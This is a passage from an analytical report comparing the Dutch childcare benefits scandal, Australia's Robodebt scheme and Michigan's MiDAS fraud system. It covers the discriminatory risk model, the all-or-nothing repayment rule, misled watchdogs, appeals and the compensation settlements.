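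Officials who checked the model's selections had too little information to know what they were looking for. The debt collectors had almost the opposite problem. They thought they already had the answer, and treated a request for an investigation as its result. Enbergs and colleagues discuss this in only a few sentences and do not say how many people lost a payment plan because of it.

The benefits office put few applicants on the register soon after the model selected them. In the 2024 study, the office had registered, within a year of the check, 28 of the 1,200 applicants selected by the model and 34 of the 1,200 in the comparison groups. The tax authority switched off the register in February 2020 because it broke privacy rules.

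A different label, "intent or gross negligence", was much more common. Dienst Toeslagen reports that 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare cases selected by the model, or about 12 per cent, led to this finding, compared with less than 1 per cent of the rent cases. People with this label could also be refused a personal payment plan. During some periods the office applied the label automatically when a debt passed a certain amount, without anyone assessing what the parent had intended. This may explain the higher rate in childcare cases, since childcare debts were often larger.

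### The regulator's findings and Amnesty's analysis

In July 2017 the tax authority told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection regulator, that nationality was not a criterion for selecting childcare benefit applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office admitted that the tax authority's earlier statements had been partly wrong or incomplete. The regulator then demanded the model's scorecards, which list the weight of each indicator, and found that they included nationality from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax authority had not documented the model's training before March 2016, although it said it had used the indicator since 2013.

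In its July 2020 report, the regulator concluded that the office had broken privacy law by keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, using nationality in the model, and using nationality in its search for organised fraud. The regulator also found the last two practices discriminatory, because the office had no good reason to treat people differently by nationality.

Nationality was somewhat relevant to the benefit because foreign nationals generally needed a right to live in the Netherlands to receive it. But the model had no indicator for whether a person was living there lawfully. A German nurse registered with her municipality met the legal condition, yet the model still classified her as non-Dutch and gave her a higher risk score.

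In December 2021 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, fined the finance minister €2.75 million. Its decision covered, among other things, the nationality indicator and the office's storage of second nationalities, some of which remained in its payment system until June 2020.

Amnesty went further than the regulator and called the model's use of nationality racial profiling, arguing that the office had assumed a link between ethnicity and crime. The ministry's explanation partly supports this, because one reason it gave for introducing the indicator was fraud by a Bulgarian group. The other was that foreign applicants had trouble with the forms, which is a reason to help them apply and does not suggest dishonesty. However, the indicator was a poor measure of ethnicity, because it did not affect the scores of Dutch citizens who also held Turkish or Moroccan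 nationality. The argument for indirect discrimination is stronger, because the model also selected people by income, household and time in the country.

Amnesty overgeneralizes when it says that people the model selected had their benefits suspended. According to the ministry, those who already received a benefit kept getting the old amount during the check. Amnesty also called the model a black box and recommended that the government stop using such systems to look for social security fraud.

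The officials may still have known an applicant's nationality. The regulator found that they looked at it in the payment system when assessing applications, which was sometimes necessary to decide entitlement. The 2024 study found no reference to nationality in its 2,400 files and concluded that nationality had played no part in the manual checks. The files can't establish this, because an official could have seen an applicant's nationality on the screen and been influenced by it without writing anything down.

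### How many victims the model selected

The available figures indicate that the risk model selected only a minority of the parents who were wrongly accused, although accounts of the scandal sometimes suggest that an algorithm picked them out. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, the government's compensation office had recognised about 5,500 as victims of the childcare benefits scandal by January 2024, while tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused. Amnesty describes the model as a "small but important" part of what happened.

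Even among the 5,500, some may have become victims for reasons other than the model. The 2024 study included 200 model-selected childcare files in which the official had left the benefit unchanged or increased it. The compensation office had recognised 58 of those applicants as victims, presumably because of how the benefits office had treated them on another occasion.

The comparison with people selected for a large benefit also suggests that the method of selection made little difference. Excluding files chosen because the applicant was a recognised victim, 146 of 500 childcare applicants selected by the model were victims, as were 145 of 500 in the comparison group. The benefits office concluded that officials had not treated the model's selections more harshly than others.

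The two outside professors who supervised the study, Rick van Baaren and Peter van der Heijden, supported its report but warned that officials might have been unnecessarily harsh in every group. The study did not assess whether any decision had been right. Its figures show a clear difference in how often officials marked applicants for manual checks in future. Where an official had stopped the childcare benefit, 91 of 100 applicants selected by the model got this mark, compared with 51 of 100 in the other group. The instructions let officials decide whether to apply it. The mark rarely led to a new request for documents, but it meant that an official had to approve any later application or change.

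Many other cases began when someone reported a suspicion. The regulator describes tips from the police, municipal health services and other parts of the tax authority, about matters such as childminders' timesheets that did not add up or a single IP address used to log in for many different parents. Such a tip could lead to an investigation of a whole childcare agency and its customers. The tax authority told the regulator that it had not used the model to choose these investigations, only to see how many of the applicants involved had high scores.

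According to the ministry's 2022 letter, the screening team that added the risk scores to its assessments also helped start group investigations, which makes the separation less clear. A high score may therefore have made a tip look more convincing. Applications from parents affected in this way would not appear among the 93,000 selected for a manual check, and nobody has published a count of these parents. PwC found in 2023 that using the scores in joint projects with other agencies had not directly led to cuts in benefits, but that finding does not show how much the scores influenced investigations within the benefits office.

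The number of recognised victims also excludes most of the people the model selected. The compensation scheme is for parents affected by the handling of childcare benefit, but more than two-thirds of the selected applications were for rent benefit. Officials cut or stopped 60 to 70 per cent of those as well. At the end of 2024 the government had not decided whether to compensate people for the use of the model itself.

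## Dutch fraud investigations and the all-or-nothing repayment rule

Many of the parents whom the risk model never selected were investigated because of the childcare provider they used. In those investigations, people chose whom to investigate, requested documents and decided what the documents proved. They still reached much the same result in case after case, because their managers had decided in advance how much a parent would have to repay if a document was missing.

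The fullest account is the Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), the report of a parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020. Parliament had asked the committee to examine the people at the top and not the role of lower-ranking officials, so the report has better evidence on the policies staff had to apply than on what staff thought of them.

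### A team to catch the organisers

In spring 2013, Dutch media reported on the Bulgarian gang whose fraud was one reason the model had a nationality indicator. Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister responsible for the tax authority, visited the benefits office that June and told staff he had had enough. In August the tax authority's managers set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a team to pursue "facilitators", people who organised fraud or made it possible for others. Its suspects included childcare centres and childminding agencies.

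CAF took tips from tax staff and from the municipal health services that inspect childcare. It could visit an agency and its childminders, but it could not stop anyone's benefit. It sent its advice to the benefits office, which could then check the agency's customers. Strong evidence of fraud went to criminal investigators and prosecutors. The committee found that CAF's childcare investigations almost never led to a prosecution, but in many of them the benefits office stopped the parents' payments.

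Investigations aimed at childcare providers also harmed parents, because parents received the benefit from the state and used it to pay the provider. Stopping the benefit cut off the provider's income. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment, which made childcare policy, planned to use this against poorly performing childminding agencies. In February 2014 its minister, Lodewijk Asscher, received a proposal to push these agencies "out of the system", partly by stopping the benefits of parents with defective records. The planners called these people "fraudulent parents", though they already knew that timesheets were missing at about 80 per cent of agencies. Asscher approved the project, but later testified that he had not realised it would target the agencies through the parents.

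The tax authority's managers knew that honest parents would be among those they checked. That same month Hans Blokpoel, the authority's general director, told his colleagues that 80 per cent of the customers in a CAF case were "wrong" and 20 per cent were good. He testified that he had assumed these percentages and had meant them as a warning. Nobody had measured them, and it is unclear whether "wrong" meant dishonest or merely incorrect. Even if the ratio was accurate, an official could not have used it to work out which group a particular parent belonged to.

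Blokpoel's superior, Peter Veld, accepted the approach despite the warning. The managers also lowered the office's threshold for stopping a benefit from "serious" doubt to "reasonable" doubt. They agreed to tell the politicians about the 20 per cent, but the item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared. Eric Wiebes, who had just replaced Weekers, could not remember anyone raising it with him.

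### The parents in CAF 11

CAF's best-known investigation, CAF 11, concerned the customers of a childminding agency called Dadim. In 2011 a municipal health service had sent in two reports about the agency. CAF visited 16 of its childminders in late 2013, and on 10 April 2014 a team at the benefits office decided to stop payments to about 302 parents. A member of that team who also worked for CAF issued the order. The order form gave either no reason or an inadequate one.

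CAF did not inspect the agency's own records until late May, more than a month after the decision. It then discussed the case with the criminal investigators and prosecutors, and they concluded that Dadim had not committed fraud. The benefits office kept treating the parents as possible fraudsters. According to the Tweede Kamer committee, this tunnel vision lasted until June 2019.

Officials, not software, made the decision of 10 April, but no official had examined any of the 302 cases individually. As in Robodebt, each person had to disprove an unchecked suspicion.

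The office used what it called a "soft stop", which took effect on a future date, and parents could send in evidence before then. In principle, an official could have caught a mistake at this point. But the office asked for a great many documents and checked them under a zero-tolerance policy, and a single missing document could cost a parent several years of benefit. Its managers had also decided in 2013 not to send reminders to people who did not reply, which may explain why officials rarely sent them in the checks prompted by the risk model.

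In their weekly reports, CAF members wrote of a "licence to disturb", and the committee concluded from these reports that the team thought parents were unlikely to be acting in good faith. The director of the benefits office, Blankestijn, complained about the tone in February 2014. Veld also received the reports but took no action.

A government advisory committee concluded in November 2019 that the office had treated the CAF 11 parents with "institutional bias". By Christmas Eve, 280 of the 287 parents then eligible had received compensation, more than five years after the order to stop their payments.

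### A shortfall of €300

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the office reclaimed the benefit for the whole year if a parent could not prove they had paid their full contribution to the childcare costs, or if there were administrative defects.

Suppose a family's childcare costs €11,000 a year. The family receives €10,000 in benefit and must pay the remaining €1,000. When an official asks for proof, the parents can document only €700 of their share. The table compares what they would owe under the rule and under three milder approaches in the committee's report.

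| Approach | Amount to repay |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing rule | €10,000 |
| Reduce the benefit by the unproven share of the contribution (30%) | €3,000 |
| Collect only the missing contribution | €300 |
| Recalculate the benefit from the costs the parents actually paid | About €273 |

The parents have usually already spent the €10,000 on childcare. The poorest families faced the largest demands because their benefits were the largest. At a hearing, a former senior official at the social affairs ministry confirmed that parents sometimes had to repay up to 25 times their own contribution. He said that this had been the standard approach and that the courts had upheld it.

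Any official who found the €300 gap in this family's file, however careful or careless, would have demanded €10,000, and so would a computer program. Officials could still make a difference before they found a shortfall, but after that the policy fixed the result. The Michigan employees who worked through the same decision tree as MiDAS were in a similar position.

### Whether the law required full repayment

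Two laws governed the benefit. The Childcare Act linked the amount to parents' means and childcare costs, and set conditions for receiving it. It did not provide that parents who only partly met a condition lost the whole benefit. The General Act on Income-Dependent Schemes, which took effect in 2005, covered payment and recovery. Bert Marseille, a law professor who testified to the committee, said Article 26 of this act required the office to reclaim the full amount of any benefit it had wrongly paid. He called the article fairly strict at first sight, though lawyers now debate whether it leaves some room for discretion.

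The repayment demand was harsh because the office treated the family's €300 shortfall as proof that it had no right to any benefit that year, and then applied Article 26 to the entire €10,000. If the office had decided that the family was entitled to €9,727, the same article would have required it to reclaim only the remaining €273.

The office made this choice in 2009, during an investigation of De Appelbloesem, a childminding agency that offered parents "free" childcare. It asked the state's lawyer whether it could cut the benefit to zero when parents had paid no contribution. He advised assessing each case individually and setting a lower benefit. He considered the stricter reading arguable, but only if parents could first try to show that they had borne some of the cost. The office adopted an even stricter version without consulting a minister, and asked the courts to confirm it. The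 Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the practice until October 2019.

The office therefore had discretion in 2009, but an official handling a file a few years later had almost none. The 2005 act contained no hardship clause to allow exceptions for unforeseen or distressing cases. The Council of State, in its other role as the government's legal adviser, had recommended such a clause. The government refused because the benefits office would have to work mechanically, and exceptions would disrupt it. Members of parliament drafted an amendment to add the clause but never put it to a vote.

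In October 2012, officials warned Weekers, the junior minister, that parents in the Appelbloesem case might have to repay as much as an average year's salary. They suggested not reclaiming money for years for which the office had already finalised the benefit. Weekers wanted to go further and collect only the parents' unpaid contribution. On 17 December his officials gave him a plan for this, which he approved. Two days later the court upheld full repayment in another parent's case. His officials then advised him to reclaim everything, and he agreed. He testified that he had not felt free to depart from the law as the highest court had interpreted it.

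Marseille was convinced that the court would have accepted a proportionate approach if the office had chosen one. Another professor, Zijlstra, wrote in a paper for the committee that this was conceivable but unlikely. The office never tried such an approach, so neither view can be tested. The government ended the all-or-nothing rule on 25 December 2019.

### A label based on the size of the debt

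Parents who could not repay at once could ask for a personal payment plan. The tax authority then set a monthly amount they could afford. After two years it stopped collecting the remaining debt, though for three more years it could deduct money from their benefits and tax refunds.

The authority refused such a plan if it thought the debt had arisen through "intent or gross negligence". Parents given this label had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, about €417 a month for the family in the example. If they fell behind, the authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home, and in principle it never stopped collecting. The label could also lead other bodies to refuse them help with their debts.

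To show intent or gross negligence, an official would need to know what the parent had done and why. During some periods the authority used the amount of the debt instead. In a February 2016 memo, officials proposed giving the label by default, without any check, to everyone who had to repay more than €3,000 in childcare benefit. This would let them deal quickly with 7,000 requests for payment plans. The Tweede Kamer committee could not establish whether the office adopted this proposal, but officials told the junior minister in November 2019 that the office used a threshold amount for the label.

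A €3,000 threshold made the all-or-nothing rule more damaging. A family that owed €300 would have been well below it and could probably have had a payment plan. The rule turned the €300 into €10,000, and the authority could then treat the size of the debt as a sign of bad faith.

From 2012 to 2019 the authority gave the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people. It later examined a sample and judged that 94 per cent of the labels were unjustified by current standards. This means that the files rarely contained good evidence of intent. Some of the people wrongly labelled may still have been dishonest, because the figure includes cases in which officials had not properly recorded their reasons or explained them to the parent.

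When officials did give a reason, it was often that the parent had reported the end of childcare late. In many cases no second official had looked at the decision. In late 2019, officials told the junior minister that past experience suggested the authority had rejected about two-thirds of all requests for a personal plan because of the label. He and the ministry's top official were shocked, according to the committee.

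### The €25 million target

In 2013 the finance ministry prepared a "business case" for stricter supervision of benefits. The benefits office would get €25 million a year for extra checks, and each year it had to earn this back by paying out less in incorrect benefits. The social affairs ministry contributed €16.5 million. Blankestijn testified that the office had used the money to hire about 100 people from April 2014, and that the ministries had clearly wanted to get their money back.

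The office therefore had more staff to do checks, but their funding depended on finding benefits to stop. In the example, refusing the family's €10,000 would bring the office much closer to its target than correcting the benefit by €300.

The target also delayed decisions on parents' objections. In December 2018, on her second working day, Blankestijn's successor had to postpone decisions on 1,950 objections by six weeks because the staff who should have handled them were doing extra checks so that the office would reach the €25 million.

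Blankestijn said that "business case Fraud" was a bad name, because the savings came from ordinary corrections, such as when an applicant did not live in the Netherlands. Weekers saw nothing wrong with a business case as long as nobody treated it as a target. But the office's management used the amount to guide its work until 2019, and the advisory committee that had examined CAF 11 called it a wholly improper incentive that had led to a form of "moral corruption".

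### The Palmen memo and earlier warnings

Officials had raised the harsh repayments with ministers several times. In August 2013 Asscher's staff wrote to him that reclaiming the whole benefit from parents who had not known the rules was "a very severe punishment". He responded by asking for better information for parents. Parents in the Appelbloesem case, who had to repay between about €8,000 and €30,000, also wrote to him, and he replied that he could not intervene in individual cases.

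Blokpoel testified that the rule had given him and his colleagues a "stomach ache". In ordinary taxation, he said, officials first asked whether a mistake was deliberate, and they usually responded by correcting it. The memo that Wiebes received in late 2014 did not convey this concern, and he remembered reading it as a warning that the tax authority was too soft. The authority proposed collecting only the missing contribution, but officials at the social affairs ministry did not want to change the rules. Wiebes had offered to speak to Asscher if the two sides could not agree, but he forgot, and his officials did not remind him.

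The most specific warning came in March 2017 from Sandra Palmen, the benefits office's legal coordinator. In a memo to its management team, she set out mistakes the office had made in CAF 11 and argued that it should compensate the parents. The managers had stopped payments to about 302 families as a group, but they decided to investigate the parents one by one before offering any compensation.

Nobody told Wiebes about the memo. That August the National Ombudsman published a critical report on CAF 11, and members of parliament asked whether the parents had been harmed unnecessarily. Wiebes replied in September that there was no sign of this, an answer he later called "idiotic". Parliament first received the memo without its most important passages, and got the full text only after the committee read out the legal advice at a hearing in 2020.

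Palmen's managers could set her advice aside without having to justify it to anyone outside the office. The Tweede Kamer committee found that the legal adviser responsible for checking that the office followed the law was less independent than similar advisers elsewhere in the tax authority. The committee listed the managers' decision to set aside Palmen's advice among the moments when ministers or senior officials could have prevented or repaired some of the harm.

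### The parliamentary inquiries of 2020 and 2024

In its December 2020 report, the committee concluded that the benefits office, parliament, the government and the administrative courts had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It said the finance ministry had run childcare benefit as a "mass process", and that the group investigations, the all-or-nothing rule and the intent label had made it almost impossible to do justice to individual circumstances. Managers and ministers received regular figures on volumes and targets, but these did not show what was happening to the parents.

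The committee traced the hard line to the coalition agreements of 2010 and 2012 and to the outcry over the Bulgarian gang. Prime Minister Mark Rutte chaired a ministerial committee on fraud from 2013, but it never discussed CAF cases and had little direct influence on the benefits office. Rutte accepted that the ministerial committee's emphasis on toughness might have led staff to feel that they could go too far.

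No minister knew about every part of the approach. DutchNews.nl's *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reported that the committee singled out Wiebes, who knew about the group investigations and their disproportionate effects. That is correct only for the end of his term, because the committee dates his knowledge to August 2017, more than three years after the order in CAF 11. The committee's chair, Van Dam (2020), said in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* that someone else always had to take the first or last step. For instance, the finance ministry believed it needed a change in the law but never put a concrete proposal to ministers.

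The government replied to the report *Ongekend onrecht* on 15 January 2021. The documents accompanying the Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021) include a scheme to pay affected parents a fixed sum quickly, so that they would not have to wait for their individual losses to be assessed.

A second parliamentary inquiry looked beyond childcare benefit to fraud policy and public service across social security and benefits. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), first concludes that wrong choices in designing, introducing, carrying out and changing legislation laid the basis for much of the misery (Tweede Kamer, 2024). The history of the all-or-nothing rule supports this, since the missing hardship clause and the choice of 2009 both came before the risk model and CAF. In a speech on receiving the report, the speaker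 said that checks and balances had simply not worked and that people who fought the system had had no chance from the start (Tweede Kamer, 2024).

The Tweede Kamer's *Rapport van de parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening* (2024) records that when parliament debated the findings that April, one member said parents had faced an excessive burden of proof while the tax authority was losing the documents they sent in. The ministry had already admitted losing documents.

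## Appeals, courts and watchdogs that could have corrected the errors

People in all three countries could challenge a debt or a fraud finding, but most of those with good grounds never did. When someone appealed and won, the agency corrected that case and usually kept its method for everyone else. An ombudsman or a higher court could examine the method itself, but in Australia and the Netherlands years passed before one of them stopped it.

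### Who got as far as an appeal

An appeal began only if the person noticed the decision, understood what was wrong with it and objected in time. In Michigan, people had 30 days, and the state had sent many of the accusations to online accounts they no longer used. Those who first learned of an accusation when the state took money from their wages had usually missed the deadline and needed a good reason for appealing late.

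People could ask the Australian department to reassess a debt at any time, but they had to work out for themselves that it had averaged their pay. Justice Murphy wrote in the Federal Court of Australia's 2021 judgment that many people on benefits were "ill-equipped to properly understand or to challenge" such debts. Even when the department wrote to people with older debts to offer a review, only about one in 160 asked for one.

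Michigan's figures give the best idea of how many errors appeals missed. When the agency re-examined its fraud findings in 2017, it left out 4,955 that had gone through appeals, about 7 per cent of the total. It then reversed roughly 44,000 of the rest, about nine times the number that had gone through appeals.

The success rates of appeals are harder to interpret. Michigan's judges upheld the agency in only 8 per cent of fraud appeals, but the decisions that reach a judge tend to be worse than average, because people who have kept their payslips are more likely to appeal than people who know they forgot to report a job. But people who have lost their papers or moved house also tend not to appeal, and both agencies billed or accused these people by default.

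Michigan's re-examination provides a rough check on the judges' figure, because it covered findings that had not been through an appeal. The agency reversed about 70 per cent of them. This suggests that the judges' figure somewhat overstated the problem, but most of the findings that nobody had successfully challenged were also wrong.

Appeals could also be expensive. Carr reports that when Michigan later refunded people, many used the money to pay the legal fees from their appeals.

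### Tribunal decisions that changed one debt at a time

Australians unhappy with the department's internal review could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could decide their cases afresh. Social security cases started at its first tier. Either side could then appeal to the second tier and, on a point of law, to the Federal Court.

Members of the first tier began rejecting averaged debts in 2017. One member, law professor Terry Carney, reasoned that the department had to prove a debt and that an average could not prove it. Justice Beach, who approved the second class action settlement in 2026, wrote that the government kept the scheme going despite "numerous decisions" of this kind. The government also had legal advice that averaging was unlawful.

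The department could do this because a first-tier decision settled only one person's debt. If a member ruled against it, the department cancelled or recalculated that debt and used averaging again in the next case. It could have appealed if it thought the member was wrong, but it did not. The second tier published its decisions, unlike the first, so an appeal risked a public ruling that other people could use.

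In 2018, someone with a debt calculated by income averaging could not look up the earlier decisions, and neither could a community lawyer advising them. They had to make the same argument from scratch, probably without knowing that it had already succeeded for others.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia identify first-tier tribunal cases that raised significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that the department's lawyers be trained to pay due regard to tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier decisions with important legal conclusions.

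Publishing decisions is probably the most useful of these measures, since it does not depend on the department's willingness to act. Senior officials had heard doubts about averaging since 2014, so another report about a lost case might not have changed their minds. Published decisions would have let claimants, journalists and members of parliament see that the department kept losing on the same point.

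### What officials told the Ombudsman in 2017

The Commonwealth Ombudsman could investigate the whole scheme on his own initiative, as Glenn did in early 2017. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, he concluded in April that the system was operating consistently with legislation and policy.

The main legal question was whether the Social Security Act allowed the department to calculate a debt from an average. The Department of Social Services had advice from 2014 in which its lawyers doubted this, and more favourable advice from early 2017. The Royal Commission later found that the 2017 advice was wrong and that someone had pressured the lawyer who wrote it.

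Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the department, met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017 and did not mention the 2014 advice. The department later gave the Ombudsman a document that combined the 2014 advice with later advice. With it came a false explanation that the Department of Human Services had revised its plans after 2014, so the earlier advice concerned a different proposal. The department withheld the lawyers' 2014 instructions, which would have shown that they were advising on essentially the same scheme. The Royal Commission found that the department withheld them deliberately and that Wilson took part in the decision.

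The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in July 2023. The anti-corruption body first decided not to investigate, then opened an investigation in April 2025 and heard from more than 40 witnesses. In its March 2026 report, it found that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman.

It made a similar finding against Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services. In 2015 he had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers while the two departments were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Social Services had doubted averaging from the start, so the deception weakened an internal check before the scheme began.

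The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four: Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister; Kathryn Campbell, the former head of the Department of Human Services; Annette Musolino, its chief lawyer; and Catherine Halbert of the Department of Social Services. The Royal Commission had also found that Halbert misled the Ombudsman or intended to. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that her conduct was not corrupt under its governing act, which is a narrower question than whether she behaved properly.

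Neither Wilson nor Withnell faces prosecution as a result. The investigators only needed proof on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. A prosecutor also could not use some of the most important admissions, which came from the investigation.

No one can know what Glenn would have done with honest answers. As Ombudsman, he could only make recommendations, and he might still have focused on the letters and the website. But if he had known that the government's own lawyers had doubted the scheme, he would have had good reason to ask for an independent legal opinion. The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser after the Attorney-General, gave one in September 2019, and the department stopped relying on averages alone within two months.

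The 2017 report made the scheme harder to criticise, because officials and ministers could point out that the Ombudsman had looked at it. The missing advice also limited his successor's 2019 report, which started from the 2017 recommendations.

The Royal Commission recommended that the law require public servants to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman, and that it give the Ombudsman a stronger power to obtain information. The anti-corruption body made no recommendations of its own because the government had already acted on the Royal Commission's proposals about the budget process and the Ombudsman.

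### The first court rulings on Robodebt

A person with an averaged debt could also sue, but the department could end the lawsuit by cancelling the debt. This happened to Madeleine Masterton, a Melbourne nurse who sued in the Federal Court in early 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid. After the department reduced her debt to zero, the court had no dispute left to decide.

Legal Aid also represented Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the department had taken to repay an averaged debt. In November 2019 the government agreed to a court order declaring that the debt was invalid and that the department had lacked adequate evidence for it. Because the government consented, the court did not hear a full argument about averaging, but its order was public and the department could not ignore it. The order concerned the legal point that tribunal members had been making since 2017.

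The law firm Gordon Legal started a class action on 19 November 2019, the day the department told its staff to stop relying on averages alone. The two sides settled in 2020 without a trial, according to Services Australia's *notice of proposed settlement* (2025). The government admitted it had lacked a proper legal basis for the debts but did not admit liability.

In June 2021, Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement of about A$112 million and declared when an averaged debt was invalid. The declaration covers debts where the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the department assumed, solely from averaged tax data, that the person had earned more than they reported. Averaging was therefore not always unlawful, since the department might also have had evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount. In the worked example, a contract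 showing steady pay might have been enough for the person who earned A$500 every fortnight, but no such evidence could exist for the student who worked only half the year.

The A$112 million settlement was modest, at less than A$300 before legal costs for each of the 381,000 people from whom the government had recovered money. Most people had already received refunds in late 2020, and Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* explains that the extra payments of September 2022 resembled the interest they could have earned on what they had repaid.

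Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration", but he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. He did not have the documents that the Royal Commission published two years later.

### The A$475 million settlement

Many of the thousands of documents released by the Royal Commission had not been available to the claimants' lawyers in 2021. In September 2024 two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the first settlement so that they could add a claim of misfeasance in public office. To prove it, they would have had to show that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or did not care whether they were, and that the officials knew of the likely harm or ignored it.

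The parties agreed to settle in July 2025, before the appeal hearing. Attorney-General Rowland announced the agreement in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* and said it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. She also blamed the "heartless and disastrous policies" of the previous government, which her party had defeated in 2022.

On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the approval of the first settlement and approved the new one. He had to decide only whether the settlement was fair, not whether any official had committed misfeasance. He thought the claim would have been stronger for 2017 onwards than for 2015, because the problems were well known by 2017. No court has tested the evidence against the officials at a trial.

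The government must pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the A$112 million from the first settlement. The additional amount consists of A$475 million for compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the settlement scheme. Members of the class action can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The table shows the fixed payments that Beach approved.

| The person's situation | Fixed payment | Further proof needed |
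|---|---|---|
| Whole debt based on averaging, and the department recovered some or all of it | A$1,750 | None |
| Averaged debt later recalculated, and the department had recovered more than the new amount | A$1,750 | None |
| Averaged debt later recalculated, and the department had recovered no more than the new amount | A$1,000 | Loss or harm caused by the averaged debt |
| Debt wholly or partly based on averaging, but the department recovered nothing | A$1,000 | Loss or harm caused by the averaged debt |
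| Debt calculated from income details the person supplied after a Robodebt letter | None | Not eligible |
| Close to someone whose death an averaged debt contributed to, and ill as a result | None | Individual assessment only |

The case of Ms C, the student in Glenn's report who turned out to owe A$507.55, shows how the categories work. If she had paid only the first A$500 she agreed to, she would have paid slightly less than she owed. She would then have to prove some loss or harm even to receive A$1,000. Because she also said she had lost her job through stress, an individual assessment might suit her better. Under that option, a claimant can receive up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness and up to A$20,000 for other non-financial harm. Claimants can also receive compensation for financial losses and aggravated damages, which have no cap.

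One person objected that this requirement makes victims prove harm from a time when many could not afford a doctor or keep records. Beach thought it was proportionate for people whose loss was not obvious. He has a point, since someone who never paid anything may have lost nothing. But the difficulty is real, and people faced the same one in 2016 when the department asked them for old payslips.

People again had to meet a deadline under the second Robodebt settlement, which required them to register by 6 March 2026, later extended to 15 May. The first settlement had not required registration. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the agency sent notices in November 2025 by post, email, text message or online inbox, depending on each person's preference. Some people had missed their original debt letters, which were sent through the same channels.

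About 116,000 people had registered when Beach gave his judgment, compared with about 433,000 people with averaged debts. Some of those who did not register may have thought the sum too small to bother with, and others may not have known about it. People who did not register get nothing under the scheme, and any compensation left over goes back to the government.

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost of Robodebt at more than A$2.4 billion. This seems to be the sum of the A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts and the two settlements. The government had collected only about A$751 million of those debts, so roughly A$1 billion of the total is money it never collected and stopped claiming.

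By October 2026 Services Australia expected to make fixed payments between that month and March 2027. It expected to make the first payments after individual assessments in mid-2028, although Beach had heard evidence in June that all of them would be finished by the end of July 2028. The government has promised that the payments will not count as taxable income or reduce anyone's benefits, but not all of the legislation was ready when it announced this. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* said the income tax exemption would follow before the end of the 2026–27 financial year.

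The litigation funder's commission is still in dispute. Beach awarded A$35 million of the compensation money to Omni Bridgeway, which had helped pay for the appeal. Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reported in late August that the company was challenging the award. A larger commission would leave less for claimants, but they might lose little because Beach expected the fund to cover individual claims at close to their full value.

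### Three lawsuits in Michigan

Michigan's administrative law judges reversed many fraud findings, but each decision cleared only one claimant. People who wanted the agency to change its procedures or pay for the harm it had caused had to go to court.

The first of these cases, Zynda, began in federal court in April 2015 with the support of the United Auto Workers union. In a settlement in early 2017, the agency agreed to changes that helped later claimants, such as using weekly wage records. But the settlement ended the case without a ruling on whether the automated findings had been lawful.

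In Bauserman, which began in a state court that September, the claimants argued that the agency had taken their wages and tax refunds without the fair procedure that Michigan's constitution guarantees. People suing the state had six months to give notice of their claim. In 2017 an appeals court counted from the date of the fraud notices and ruled that the claimants were too late. On that reasoning, someone who never saw the fraud notice could lose the right to sue before learning of the accusation. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court instead counted from the date the agency took the money, which brought two of the three named claimants within the limit.

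In 2022 the same court ruled four to three that people could claim damages from the state for this kind of violation of its constitution. This was the most important legal result of the three cases because it allowed more than refunds and also applied beyond MiDAS.

The state then agreed to pay US$20 million, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024. Carr says it covered about 3,000 people, who had waited nearly nine years. That is an average of about US$6,700 each before legal fees. The state had already reimbursed people for money it had wrongly taken, so the settlement was meant to compensate for the consequences, which for some included repossessed cars, lost homes and bankruptcy. Carr reports that some people were still failing credit checks. Roughly 40,000 people had received fraud findings, so the settlement did not cover most of them.

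The third case, Cahoo, tested whether individuals and companies could be liable. Five people brought claims under the federal constitution against agency officials and the contractors who had worked on MiDAS. The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects public employees from being sued unless they violated a clearly established right. In January 2019 a federal appeals court refused to dismiss the claim on this ground. It considered it clearly established that people have a right to proper notice and a chance to respond before they lose property.

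That ruling allowed the case to continue but did not find any official liable. Judge Lawson then refused to allow a class action, partly because staff had been involved in some cases and not in others. Vague records of who had decided each case therefore made it harder for claimants to sue together.

### The Dutch court that approved full repayment

In the Netherlands, a parent first had to object to the benefits office itself. If the office rejected the objection, the parent could go to a district court and then to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. In an August 2017 report on 232 families in the CAF 11 investigation, the National Ombudsman found that the office had sometimes taken years to decide objections. In the meantime, parents had trouble applying for childcare benefit again.

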